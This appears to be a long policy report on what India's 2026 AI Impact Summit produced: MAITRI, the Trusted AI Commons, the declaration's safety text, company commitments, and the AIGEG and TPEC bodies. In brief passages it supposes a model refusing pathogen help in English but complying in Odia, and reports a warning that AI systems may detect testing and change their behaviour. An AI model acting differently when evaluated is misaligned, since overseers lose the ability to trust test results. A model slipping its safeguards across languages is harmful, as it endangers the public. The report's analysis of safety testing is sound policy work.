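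The issue note attached to the circular identified four resources that are unevenly spread around the world: computing power, datasets, foundation models (large models that others can adapt) and skilled people. It proposed treating them as global public goods, following the example of India's digital public infrastructure, the shared identity and payment systems on which government and private companies build services. It also raised the questions of how countries could pool infrastructure and what rich countries, technology companies and development institutions should contribute.

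Garg later described the process as bottom-up. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), a podcast with notes, attributes the agenda to consultations and bilateral talks, not to the positions of countries already ahead in AI. The circular complicates that account a little, because the first meeting's agenda already included a presentation of "deliverables" before the open discussion. The organisers may only have offered suggestions, and the concerns countries raised, such as dependence on foreign platforms, probably affected the text. But India started with a clear view of the problem and at least some idea of the result.

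By December the Charter had a working title. Carnegie India's account of the stocktaking session mentions shared infrastructure, open innovation, respect for data sovereignty and "blended financing", which usually means using public or charitable money to attract commercial investment. Carnegie India also argues that work on access had to become institutional after the summit for access to remain affordable and continuous. The declaration describes the finished Charter as a framework for promoting access to resources, supporting local innovation and strengthening "resilient AI ecosystems". This description does not mention financing or a permanent institution.

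The group's second output, a platform called MAITRI (Hindi for "friendship"), was more practical. Garg presented it on 20 February, the day after the declaration. MAITRI stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). It would help countries find computing power, datasets and open-source models, partly by improving the use of existing processors and reducing transaction costs. In principle, a researcher in one country could use idle processors in another without their governments negotiating a new agreement each time.

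Garg described MAITRI as something still "to be developed". Countries could adopt the parts they wanted and adapt them to their own laws. The idea seems to have been new even to its presenters. In another session, covered in Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network*, Garg gave a slightly different version of the full name and at first forgot what the T stood for. More importantly, the signatories took note of the Charter in the declaration but did not mention MAITRI, the platform that might put it into practice.

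Other speakers at the 20 February session raised practical problems. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, a network of donors, argued that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share processors. Many countries also require companies to process data within their borders. Delay hardly matters during model training, which can run unattended for days, but it matters more when a finished model has to respond to users. Participants at Carnegie India's December event thought most countries in the Global South needed computing power mainly for responding to users. Seow preferred that countries buy together and negotiate lower prices, which avoids the problem of distance.

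Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, objected to the idea of "diffusion". He compared it to trickle-down economics, in which a few places build up technology and everyone else waits for the benefits to spread. The Charter's supporters could reply that they added "democratic" for this reason, but the Charter is voluntary, so those who already have the resources still decide whether to share them, which is close to the arrangement Dhar criticised.

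The session also addressed what sharing would take. Shikoh Gitau, a technology entrepreneur who studies African demand for computing, estimated that Africa needed 2.5 million GPU hours a year (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The continent had access to about 5% of that, and Gitau expected the need to reach 7.5 million hours over the next three years.

About 285 processors running around the clock for a year would supply 2.5 million hours, less than 1% of the total time available on the 38,000 processors in India's portal. The Press Information Bureau gives a typical international price of more than Rs 200 an hour, so a year's supply would cost roughly Rs 50 crore, or about 1% of the Mission's five-year budget for computing power. If Gitau's estimate is even roughly right, India could have given MAITRI a convincing start by pledging a modest amount of processor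 time. India is not known to have done so, and Gitau was instead pursuing 1.5 million hours through the United Nations Development Programme.

The work had some support from outside government. NeGD's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes* (2026) also records that Garg launched a working report on access to computing, *Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures*, at the same session. Kalpa Impact, an organisation working with Garg's group, had prepared the report and planned to revise it over the following months in response to comments. Such research could help MAITRI's designers, but they would still need money for processors and staff.

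In mid-May, three months after the summit, Garg described the Charter and MAITRI as foundations and said the real work was beginning. Singh and Garg's notes call the Charter a "collective commitment" adopted in the declaration, which again goes further than the declaration's wording. The notes give no opening date or budget for MAITRI.

The closest later development came on 9 October 2026. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that India had become one of ten pilot countries in the AI for Good Lab, a programme of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). India is to contribute its experience with shared computing, open datasets and digital public infrastructure. MAITRI covers much the same subjects, but India's Department of Telecommunications organised the launch workshop with the ITU, and there is no established link to Garg's group.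 The lab could eventually take on some of MAITRI's purpose, or it could equally make a separate platform unnecessary.

By late 2026, MAITRI had clearly passed only the causation test. The idea came out of a summit working group, and nothing suggests that India would have proposed it at that time without one. An order, a budget, a secretariat, a working website and a first exchange of resources all remain "not shown". The Charter's text is complete, but the same items are "not shown" for any mechanism that might carry it out.

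### The handover to Switzerland

The declaration contains no instructions for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It includes no request for Switzerland to continue the seven themes, keep the working groups or report on what happened to their outputs, and it sets no date for India to do so.

India does not appear to have formally dissolved the groups, and it may not have needed to, because they were part of the preparations for one event. Under the circular for the Democratizing AI Resources group, the secretariat was to destroy delegates' personal data when the summit ended. This was ordinary privacy practice, but an organiser planning a permanent group would normally want to keep its members' details. The groups most likely lapsed. None is known to have met since February 2026, and there is no public confirmation that any was renewed or transferred to Switzerland.

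Switzerland co-chaired the Inclusion group, so it knows the process firsthand. It could adopt that group's platform or ask India for a progress report in Geneva. It has no obligation to do either, and hosts in this series have tended to set their own agendas, as India did.

Responsibility therefore falls back on Indian institutions, particularly MeitY. The two officials who explained the summit's outcomes on NeGD's programme in April were Mohammed Y. Safirulla K., the MeitY director who had sent working-group invitations for the secretariat, and Khushal Wadhawan, who manages AI policy at the IndiaAI Mission. They and their colleagues know what the groups agreed and whom to call in other governments. The Mission also has the processors and datasets that several of the outputs would need, but the public record shows no instruction for it to spend any of its money on the outputs.

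## What the summit agreed on frontier safety

Of the seven working groups, Safe and Trusted AI had the subject that most obviously included severe harm from frontier AI. The governments' summit declaration mentions the group's two outputs, the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note on AI governance, and a group of AI companies signed separate voluntary commitments. These texts cover trust, languages and access at length, but none is known to require anyone to test a frontier model for danger.

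### The Safe and Trusted AI working group

Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras co-chaired the group with Brazil and Japan. He had also led the committee that drafted the AI Governance Guidelines, so he had a large part in both India's domestic framework and its international proposals on safety. In the June podcast, Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), Ravindran recalls that the three chairs agreed from the start that regulation should not hold back the adoption of AI. He says they discussed mechanisms and wording but never disagreed about substance.

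The group had no company members, so frontier developers did not write the safety proposals. But Ravindran says Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea of the Commons when the group suggested it. Their support committed them to little, because the Commons would collect tests without requiring any company to run them.

The working group met in Chennai in December 2025. The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced an inauguration on the evening of the 10th, followed on the 11th by a full-day conference and a closed, hybrid meeting of the group. The group probably met in Chennai again on 10 January 2026. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* (2026) does not name the group that met that day, but no other group is known to have met in the city.

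IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) describes the aim of the December event as AI that is "technically reliable and socially safe". IIT Madras later reported that speakers discussed the growing number of AI safety incidents worldwide and how to turn responsible-AI principles into mechanisms that work in local conditions. These terms are broad enough to cover both severe risks and a chatbot that gives a farmer the wrong advice about a subsidy.

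In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission had described an early version of the library, the "Trust Commons", as dealing with bias, deepfakes and the watermarking of AI-generated content. This work addresses real problems, but it is not normally considered frontier safety.

Given its brief and Ravindran's priorities as chair, the group was always likely to concentrate on everyday uses of AI. When his interviewer asked which safety risk still gets too little attention, he chose people's emotional dependence on AI. He also named "existential risk" and "explainability" as the two most overused terms in AI safety. He does take the wider field seriously, and recommended an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

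### The Trusted AI Commons

Ravindran argues that developing countries lack datasets, tools and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that suit their conditions. Some exist, but they are scattered. The Commons would put them in one place, along with testing protocols and advice for users with little money or data. A state health department choosing a chatbot for rural clinics, for example, could look up a test for medical errors in Marathi instead of commissioning its own.

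At the summit, the Commons existed mainly on paper. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons" among the official documents. The first effort to fill the library came through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. On 17 February it invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March, both for its existing online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and for the "upcoming" Commons. Its partners in the call included Mozilla, the French developer Mistral AI and the UK AI Security Institute. The OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs* (2026) also lists contributing to the Commons among the priorities of members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD.

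Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in a weekly sympathetic to the government, said in April that the framework established a "living platform". This was premature, since Ravindran said in June that his colleagues had started gathering material and that an announcement would come soon. He understood that India would host the Commons but did not say which institution would run it.

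He also acknowledged that the Commons had not received enough budget commitments to develop new tests, so it would start by collecting other people's work and making it easier to find. He hoped this would reveal what was missing and that research funding would follow. Abhishek Singh had earlier said India would propose a common funding facility for the summit's shared resources. Such a facility might have paid for this research, but no money from one is known to have reached the Commons.

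The Commons was therefore not open to users in June 2026. A launch between then and December, a government order and a dedicated budget are all "not shown". The Commons passes the causation test because it came out of a summit working group, though the OECD's catalogue already provides part of the same service.

India has proposed similar libraries before. Basu's *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (2026) describes the Commons as a case of "repository diplomacy", alongside a collection of digital public infrastructure projects India launched during its G20 presidency and a cybersecurity portal it has promoted at the United Nations. Basu argues that these libraries let India lead among developing countries without taking a side that might offend Washington, Beijing or anyone else. They can be useful, but a list of good practices does not supply the technology or money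 to follow them, and it may leave out criticism. The G20 precedent is mildly encouraging, since MeitY has maintained that collection and could do the same for the Commons.

The Commons might support frontier safety. The OECD's call covered tools for safety and security as well as trustworthiness, and one partner, the UK AI Security Institute, tests models for cyber and biological threats. Some of its methods could end up in the library. The most sensitive tests are less suitable, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain dangerous information.

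### The guidance note

In the declaration, governments treat the guidance note as part of the Commons, but it is a separate document with a different purpose. Ravindran describes it as a list of issues that any national AI policy should address. Some of these concern regulation, and others concern what he calls enablement, such as training people and providing computing power. The drafters borrowed principles from India's AI Governance Guidelines, which Ravindran presents as one example of how a country could apply the note.

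Twenty-two countries endorsed the note, about a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. Ravindran thinks almost none of them would have endorsed a prescriptive note. He may be right, but the lack of prescriptions was a serious weakness, because a government could endorse the note without changing any policy.

### What governments put in the declaration

The declaration's three-sentence passage on this subject is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", although the working group was called Safe and Trusted AI. In the first sentence, the signatories describe secure, trustworthy and robust AI as the basis for public trust and economic benefits. In the second, they recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policies that leave room for innovation. The third is about the Commons and the guidance note.

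The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs comes closest to addressing frontier risk in half a sentence, where the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They do not promise to act on these "security aspects", which could equally mean a model that helps hackers attack a power grid or a hospital chatbot that leaks patient records.

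Diplomats had settled this wording before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, circulated on 10 February, with exactly the same passage. Nothing that leaders and experts said in New Delhi about severe risks changed the safety text.

At Bletchley, by contrast, India, China and the United States joined a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Singh's Carnegie India collection, Tejas Bharadwaj counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. Rai finds a similar fall in uses of the word "risk" across each summit's main documents, from 57 at Bletchley to 26 in Seoul, one in Paris and none in New Delhi.

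Most of that fall happened before India's turn as host. A missing word also doesn't necessarily show a lack of interest, because Rai finds neither "inclusive" nor "equitable" in the New Delhi declaration, and India cared a great deal about both. The declaration has fewer than 1,000 words. Rai's counts also contain at least one mistake, since they show no word beginning with "open" even though the declaration mentions open-source applications.

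The move from "safe" to "secure" need not have weakened anything. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Bharadwaj notes that such institutes now test for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats. But the British institute has staff to run those tests, while the governments in New Delhi adopted the new wording without assigning anyone to do the work.

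This makes Britain's support for the declaration a little surprising. It had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the text did not go far enough on national security. The New Delhi text goes no further on any specific threat. Britain may have decided that a vague declaration with nearly everyone's support was better than another split.

At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, rejected global governance of AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he argued that international bodies could use safety as a reason to create central oversight that stifles innovation. The declaration did not conflict with the American position because it praised voluntary measures by industry.

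### What the companies promised

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh's collection counts thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Ravindran recalls that two companies declined to sign, but he does not name them and nobody has publicly confirmed his account.

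ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) sets out the two promises. Under the first, companies will either publish, before the next summit, statistics on how people use their AI systems, based on anonymised and aggregated data, or contribute such statistics to an international project. The statistics are meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and education.

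The second concerns languages. Companies will evaluate how well their systems work in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and work with local organisations on tests for underrepresented languages. Each company chooses the languages, tests and systems it evaluates.

Neither promise is about preventing severe harm. The voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, which Rai summarises, were largely about that.

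| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies test | Dangerous risks, before and after release | Performance in selected languages and cultural contexts |
| Limits on risk | Companies define thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
| If a model is too dangerous | Do not deploy it unless they can reduce the risk | None |
| Protection against theft | Security controls for unreleased models | None |
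| What companies publish | Their safety frameworks | Statistics on how people use AI |

The New Delhi commitments do not replace the Seoul ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both, so their earlier promises to test for danger still stand, though these are voluntary. The four Indian developers do not appear to have signed in Seoul. New Delhi was a chance for them to make a first international promise on severe risks, but the organisers did not ask for one.

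Language tests could still contribute to frontier safety. A model might refuse to help someone make a pathogen when asked in English but comply when asked in Odia, because its developer trained the safeguards mostly on English. A company that checked for this would be testing for severe harm, and India would be a good place to do it. But the commitment is to improve performance and users' experience, so a company could meet it by measuring translation quality alone.

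Better language tests are valuable even without any link to weapons, because people who speak languages with little training data often get worse answers from AI. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the non-binding promise as an achievement that followed years of research and advocacy. Companies had not previously made a joint promise of this kind at a summit.

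Ravindran makes a broader case for the usage statistics. He argues that governments cannot judge a risk they have not measured, and he considers it a safety issue when AI takes over a job it is not ready to do alone. By that definition, adoption figures are safety information. But they would help a labour ministry much more than a team looking for dangerous capabilities, since a model can have such a capability long before its use appears in the statistics.

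The Asia Group says companies will likely report their progress through the existing, voluntary Hiroshima AI Process framework. The deadline for the usage statistics is the Geneva summit in 2027, so no signatory could have missed it by December 2026.

### Did impact displace safety?

The criticism began before the summit. Writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Trisha Ray objected that India had made safety one of seven themes when the other six depended on it. Ray's example is a system that advises small farmers on pests and crops. If its developers train it to be accurate on average, it may give confident but ruinous advice in an unusual season. Ray also warned that some AI systems may detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which could defeat national testing programmes.

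After the summit, critics focused on what governments had left out. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported complaints that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told Fortune that people had discussed loss of control, national security and child safety "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". He said those discussions had not reached the official outcome.

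Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control. He was less disappointed because he considered it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and he hoped that binding international agreements would follow.

The defence of India's approach is partly about fairness. In poorer countries, AI could improve basic health care and schooling for very large numbers of people. Ravindran thinks it would have been wrong to frame that conversation by starting with a "0.0001 percent existential risk", a number he seems to have picked for effect. Singh argues that spreading AI and using it for development are legitimate aims for international cooperation in their own right, and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. Earlier summits had focused mostly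 on the concerns of the minority of countries that build frontier models.

Ravindran argues that the summit did not neglect safety, estimating that more than 60% of its events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That category is too broad to settle the argument, because it would include a session on cheaper processors. Carnegie India's written summary of the interview makes the claim sound stronger by replacing "access" with "trust".

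The critics are mostly right about the texts. The declaration names no severe risk, and the company commitments contain no test for one. Brakel is less right about child safety. The declaration does not mention children, but IndiaAI's list of official outcomes includes a document on AI and child safety, and Modi called at the summit for AI that is safe for children. Discussion of frontier safety also went beyond the corridors. AI Safety Connect's *Shared Responsibility*, a satellite event for industry, was about how companies manage frontier risk, but it had no formal route into the declaration, and the text was already finished by then.

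Development is a legitimate aim, as the defenders say, but it doesn't explain the silence on severe risks. A sentence about cyberattacks or biological misuse would not have reduced the computing power available to hospitals. Countries that rely on AI for basic services may also have more to lose from a serious attack. By June, Ravindran himself was alarmed by models that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and he acknowledged that India would have to depend on foreign models to defend itself.

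A more likely explanation is that India wanted as many signatures as possible, including those of the United States and China, and avoided subjects that might discourage governments from signing. This is a guess, because no public record shows which governments asked for which changes, but it fits the finished text better than the idea that there wasn't room for both diffusion and safety.

### Obligations on Indian bodies

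As far as is known, none of these documents requires an Indian ministry, regulator or laboratory to act on frontier safety. The Commons is supposed to have a host in India, but its public descriptions do not name the host or set a date. The guidance note leaves each government to decide what to do with it.

BharatGen's signature on the company commitments is the closest thing to a promise by a publicly funded Indian institution. The project is supposed to publish or contribute usage statistics before the Geneva summit and evaluate its models in some languages. It has not promised to test them for severe harm. This omission matters less than it would for OpenAI, because BharatGen's models are well short of the frontier.

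The declaration does not reach mention in policy, the lowest of the three levels of foothold, because "potential security aspects" neither names a severe risk nor calls for work on one. India had reached that level three months earlier with its AI Governance Guidelines, which were more explicit about loss of control than the declaration. The guidance note may repeat some of the Guidelines' warnings, but that would only be another mention.

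The summit did not give any Indian body a formal mandate. The AI Safety Institute was the natural candidate, but Ray had noted months before that it was not on the agenda. The summit also did not create working capacity. An Indian laboratory could one day take useful tests from the Commons, but it would have to find staff, money and access to frontier models elsewhere.

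## The governance bodies created in April 2026

On 13 April 2026, eight weeks after the summit opened, MeitY issued two orders. One created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), in which ministers and senior officials are to coordinate AI policy across the government. The other created the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), which advises AIGEG. Nearly all of the two bodies' tasks come from two documents that the government had published before the summit began, so the timing alone does not show that the bodies resulted from the summit.

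### What the AI Governance Guidelines proposed

The older of the two documents, the AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025, grew out of the Principal Scientific Adviser's advisory group. Inc42's *Advisory Group Constituted To Build AI Regulatory Framework* reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told Parliament the group would write India-specific guidelines for trustworthy and inclusive AI. Its subcommittee included Balaraman Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT.

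The subcommittee's January 2025 draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, which MeitY's drafting committee, chaired by Ravindran, reviewed. According to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Ghosh and Sharma served again, alongside Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan and several officials. The committee included no one from a sectoral regulator.

The committee took its seven principles from a regulator, adapting them from a report on AI in finance that a Reserve Bank of India committee had published in August 2025. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution, other things being equal. The drafters wanted India to govern the uses of AI through existing laws and regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology, and they saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. They also advised regulators to avoid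 licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary, and preferred voluntary measures that the government could make compulsory later.

Under this approach, many ministries and regulators each deal with part of the subject. The drafters therefore recommended an AI Governance Group to coordinate them, an expert committee to advise the group, and adequate resources for the AI Safety Institute. They wanted the group to be small and permanent, with the authority to make decisions.

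The *India AI Governance Guidelines* listed the two new committees as short-term priorities but set no date. MeitY had not created them by 15 February 2026, the day before the summit. A government backgrounder of the same title, published that day, repeats the recommendation to establish them.

### The Economic Survey's separate council

The other document was the Economic Survey, the Finance Ministry's annual review of the economy, published on 29 January 2026. Its chapter on AI, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, proposed an AI Economic Council. The ministry's economists were worried about jobs. India has a large workforce, much of it informal, and they thought unchecked automation could destabilise the economy.

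The council was to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption". It would work with companies on a ten-year roadmap showing which jobs and regions AI would affect most, and would assess the effects on workers before adoption. It might also have the power to sort AI uses into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". The economists wanted strict limits on surveillance, the monitoring of workers and opaque automated decisions.

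They welcomed MeitY's planned Governance Group but intended the council to be separate and to have moral as well as technological aims, as Business Standard (2026) also reported. MeitY instead combined the two proposals, which is why AIGEG has "Economic" in its name.

### AIGEG's members and tasks

MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) is an office memorandum, an executive order that the minister can issue without Parliament's approval. It lists the group's ten members by office. Ashwini Vaishnaw chairs the group as minister for electronics and information technology, Prasada is vice-chair, and MeitY's secretary convenes it.

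The membership differs considerably from what the Guidelines suggested, although the drafters had called their own list illustrative.

| | Governance Group, as proposed | AIGEG, as created |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for electronics and IT |
| Science and technology | MeitY; science and telecommunications departments | The same, plus the Principal Scientific Adviser |
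| Policy advice | NITI Aayog | NITI Aayog |
| Economy | No economic ministry | Chief Economic Adviser; Department of Economic Affairs |
| Security | Ministry of Home Affairs | National Security Council Secretariat |
| Foreign affairs | Ministry of External Affairs | None |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, finance and others | None |

A minister in the chair gives AIGEG more political weight than a scientific adviser could. It also ties the group more closely to MeitY, which holds three of the ten seats, including the chair. The ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission, so its minister, Vaishnaw, is responsible for spreading AI while also leading a body that should sometimes advise delay. The Survey's separate council might have found it easier to give that advice.

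The group has nine tasks. MeitY took six almost word for word from the Guidelines:

- coordinate policy across ministries and sectoral regulators;
- review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines to hold firms accountable under Indian law;
- oversee national initiatives on AI governance;
- promote responsible innovation and beneficial uses;
- study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments;
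- develop India's position and strategy on AI governance.

The remaining three come from the Economic Survey. AIGEG is to work with industry and other interested groups to draw up the ten-year roadmap, which must estimate how far AI will replace workers and how far it will assist them. It must assess labour-market effects in advance and prepare transition plans that allow for informal work, uneven skills and regional differences. It must also sort AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

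The sorting depends on readiness, which MeitY defines by the available data, skills, legal frameworks and workers' capacity to adjust. Software that helps radiologists read chest X-rays might go under "deploy" if hospitals have good data and enough staff to check the results. A system that replaces call-centre workers might go under "defer" until those workers have other jobs to move to. The order does not set out a procedure for these decisions or any consequence for ignoring them, so a company could apparently sell a product for a "defer" use without breaking any rule.

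This scheme would do little about frontier risk because it classifies uses rather than models, and its criteria do not include severe harm. For example, a general-purpose model that can find flaws in banking software might still be ready for use in many harmless applications.

MeitY left out the Survey's limits on surveillance and worker monitoring. It also gave AIGEG a large labour task without including the ministries responsible for labour, education or skills as members. The Chief Economic Adviser can provide the economic analysis, but other ministries would have to carry out most transition plans.

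AIGEG passes the order test more clearly than the resources test. MeitY's officials can presumably do the group's paperwork, and its members already have staff in their departments, but the order provides no budget, dedicated staff or meeting schedule.

### The absence of sectoral regulators

The Guidelines had suggested seats for the telecommunications and competition regulators, the Data Protection Board, and sectoral bodies such as the Reserve Bank and the securities regulator, but AIGEG includes none of them. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, Nadkarni calls this a notable gap that raised questions about how comprehensive the new structure is.

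IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* describes a division of labour in which AIGEG aligns policy across sectors and regulators keep their own roles. There is a reasonable case for this. The Guidelines named 14 bodies for a group that was supposed to be small, and AIGEG has ten members. Regulators also need some independence from ministers, and regular meetings chaired by Vaishnaw might weaken it.

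The omission is still a weakness, because the Guidelines leave most enforcement to regulators. Suppose a bank's AI agent turns down loan applicants using personal data it should not have used. The Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board would both have an interest, and their instructions to the bank could conflict. Preventing such conflicts is AIGEG's first task, but neither regulator is a member.

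Some regulators are indirectly represented in AIGEG. The telecommunications department has a seat and can speak about its sector, and MeitY is responsible for the data protection law. The Competition Commission has no similar representation because its parent ministry, Corporate Affairs, is not a member either. The order does not prevent AIGEG from inviting regulators, but someone in the group would first have to notice that a regulator's work is at stake.

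The exclusion of the Ministry of External Affairs is odd for a similar reason. AIGEG is responsible for India's position on AI governance, and TPEC is to advise on diplomacy. In October 2026, six months after AIGEG's creation, a parliamentary committee expressed surprise that India had no single written strategy linking technology with foreign policy and called for a new coordination body, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026). The committee was considering technology in general, not judging AIGEG, but a seat for the ministry might have narrowed the gap it described.

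### TPEC's members and duties

MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) appoints six members:

- the secretary of MeitY, as chair;
- Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras;
- Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar;
- a representative of Nasscom;
- a representative of the Data Security Council of India, an industry body that Nasscom founded;
- a representative of MAIT, the association of information technology hardware makers.

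TPEC is to brief AIGEG on important questions of AI policy, new and emerging capabilities, potential risks, gaps in regulation, developments abroad and India's AI diplomacy. MeitY again copied from the Guidelines, so closely that the order still calls the parent body "the AI Governance Group". In News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), the ministry says that AIGEG sets the direction and TPEC turns technical and policy questions into advice AIGEG can use.

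The committee is narrower than the one the drafters had in mind. They wanted experts in frontier technologies, machine learning, law, public administration and national security, including law enforcement. TPEC has two academics, one civil servant and three industry representatives. The industry representatives may well know about law or security, but MeitY reserved no seat for a lawyer, a police specialist or anyone from civil society. Half the committee represents companies that AIGEG is supposed to hold accountable, and will help identify gaps in the rules for those companies. Industry advice is useful, particularly on what is technically possible, but few TPEC members are in a position to challenge it.

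The duty to report on new capabilities is the part of the April orders closest to frontier safety. If a new model could plan a cyberattack on a power grid, TPEC would be the natural body to explain the danger to ministers, with the National Security Council Secretariat present. The drafters had also suggested that law-enforcement agencies work with TPEC and the AI Safety Institute on using reports of AI incidents to protect power grids, telecommunications networks and nuclear plants. TPEC's order does not mention that work.

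The orders fall just short of a formal mandate for frontier safety. AIGEG must study emerging risks and TPEC must identify them, but neither has the task of testing for, preventing or limiting severe harm. "Risks" could also mean bias or job losses, which the orders make at least as easy to pursue as severe harm. TPEC could read a foreign laboratory's evaluation of a dangerous model and explain it to AIGEG, but it has no laboratory or technical staff of its own to check the result.

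### Who carried over from the summit

Ravindran, who co-chaired the summit's Safe and Trusted AI working group before joining TPEC, is the strongest personal link between the two. But he was central to Indian AI governance before the summit, so his appointment is weak evidence that the summit led to TPEC.

None of the other six Indian working-group chairs is a named member of either body, though Abhay Karandikar's post as secretary of the Department of Science and Technology comes with a seat on AIGEG. Ghosh worked on both the Guidelines and the summit but has no seat on AIGEG, because NITI Aayog's chief executive represents the think tank. T. G. Sitharam has no seat on either body. His Human Capital group discussed workforce transition in Guwahati, as Digital India's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), IndiaAI, Government of Assam* records, but MeitY took AIGEG's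 labour tasks from the Economic Survey rather than from the group's playbook.

The officials who ran the summit provide more continuity. Vaishnaw and Prasada lead AIGEG, while S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, convenes AIGEG and chairs TPEC. They could carry the summit's unfinished work into the new bodies without a formal handover, but they could just as easily leave it out, since neither order mentions the summit, its working groups or the Trusted AI Commons.

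### The public record since April

MeitY announced AIGEG on 16 April and TPEC two days later. No meetings, decisions or publications by either body are publicly known, so the result of the output test is "not shown" for both. In May, Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* listed the order of 13 April as the only event in AIGEG's timeline. Such committees often meet without publishing minutes, so AIGEG may have done work that is not public.

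Two weeks after AIGEG's creation, unnamed officials gave the fullest account of its plans in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). They expected the group to press for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. The framework would apply to every company offering AI services in India, set clearer boundaries for their products and provide regulatory sandboxes. One official argued that the existing rules for internet companies did not deal with the different problems AI presents.

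That was a marked change from the Guidelines, which had found no need for an AI law five months earlier. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because a legal framework could consist of amendments to current laws, which the Guidelines favoured where there were gaps. The Guidelines also left room for new laws in the long term as risks changed. Still, the officials were talking about a framework for AI companies as such, while the Guidelines favoured regulating the uses of AI sector by sector.

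The officials also expected AIGEG to steer most funding towards a few uses in health care, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, so none would be due before April 2027. The order gives AIGEG no budget of its own, so it would have to direct money that other bodies hold. The ministries responsible for health, agriculture and education are not members, which could make that harder. Reskilling was another priority, and the officials planned consultations to identify the jobs most at risk.

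MeitY kept working on regulation after April, but it has not publicly credited either body with the results. In July, Krishnan said India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would impose safeguards without stifling innovation, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He chairs TPEC, so its discussions may have informed his view, though he was describing the government's position. The ministry later promised a consultation paper on an AI law, but the paper was overdue by 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

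On 31 October Krishnan launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Banks and other financial firms were the first to use DEPA, an Indian system for sharing data with permission. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* had discussed extending it to the data that developers use to train models. The guidelines said this could make the use of personal data easier to audit, but warned that privacy tools can reduce a model's performance and that DEPA does little about harm after training.

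The handbook shows that MeitY was still acting on the Guidelines a year after publishing them, but neither AIGEG nor TPEC is known to have produced it. Other short-term items in the Guidelines would suit the two bodies well, including an Indian system for classifying AI risks and a circular explaining which existing laws apply to AI. Completing either item would be good evidence that the new structure was working.

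### Whether the summit caused or hastened them

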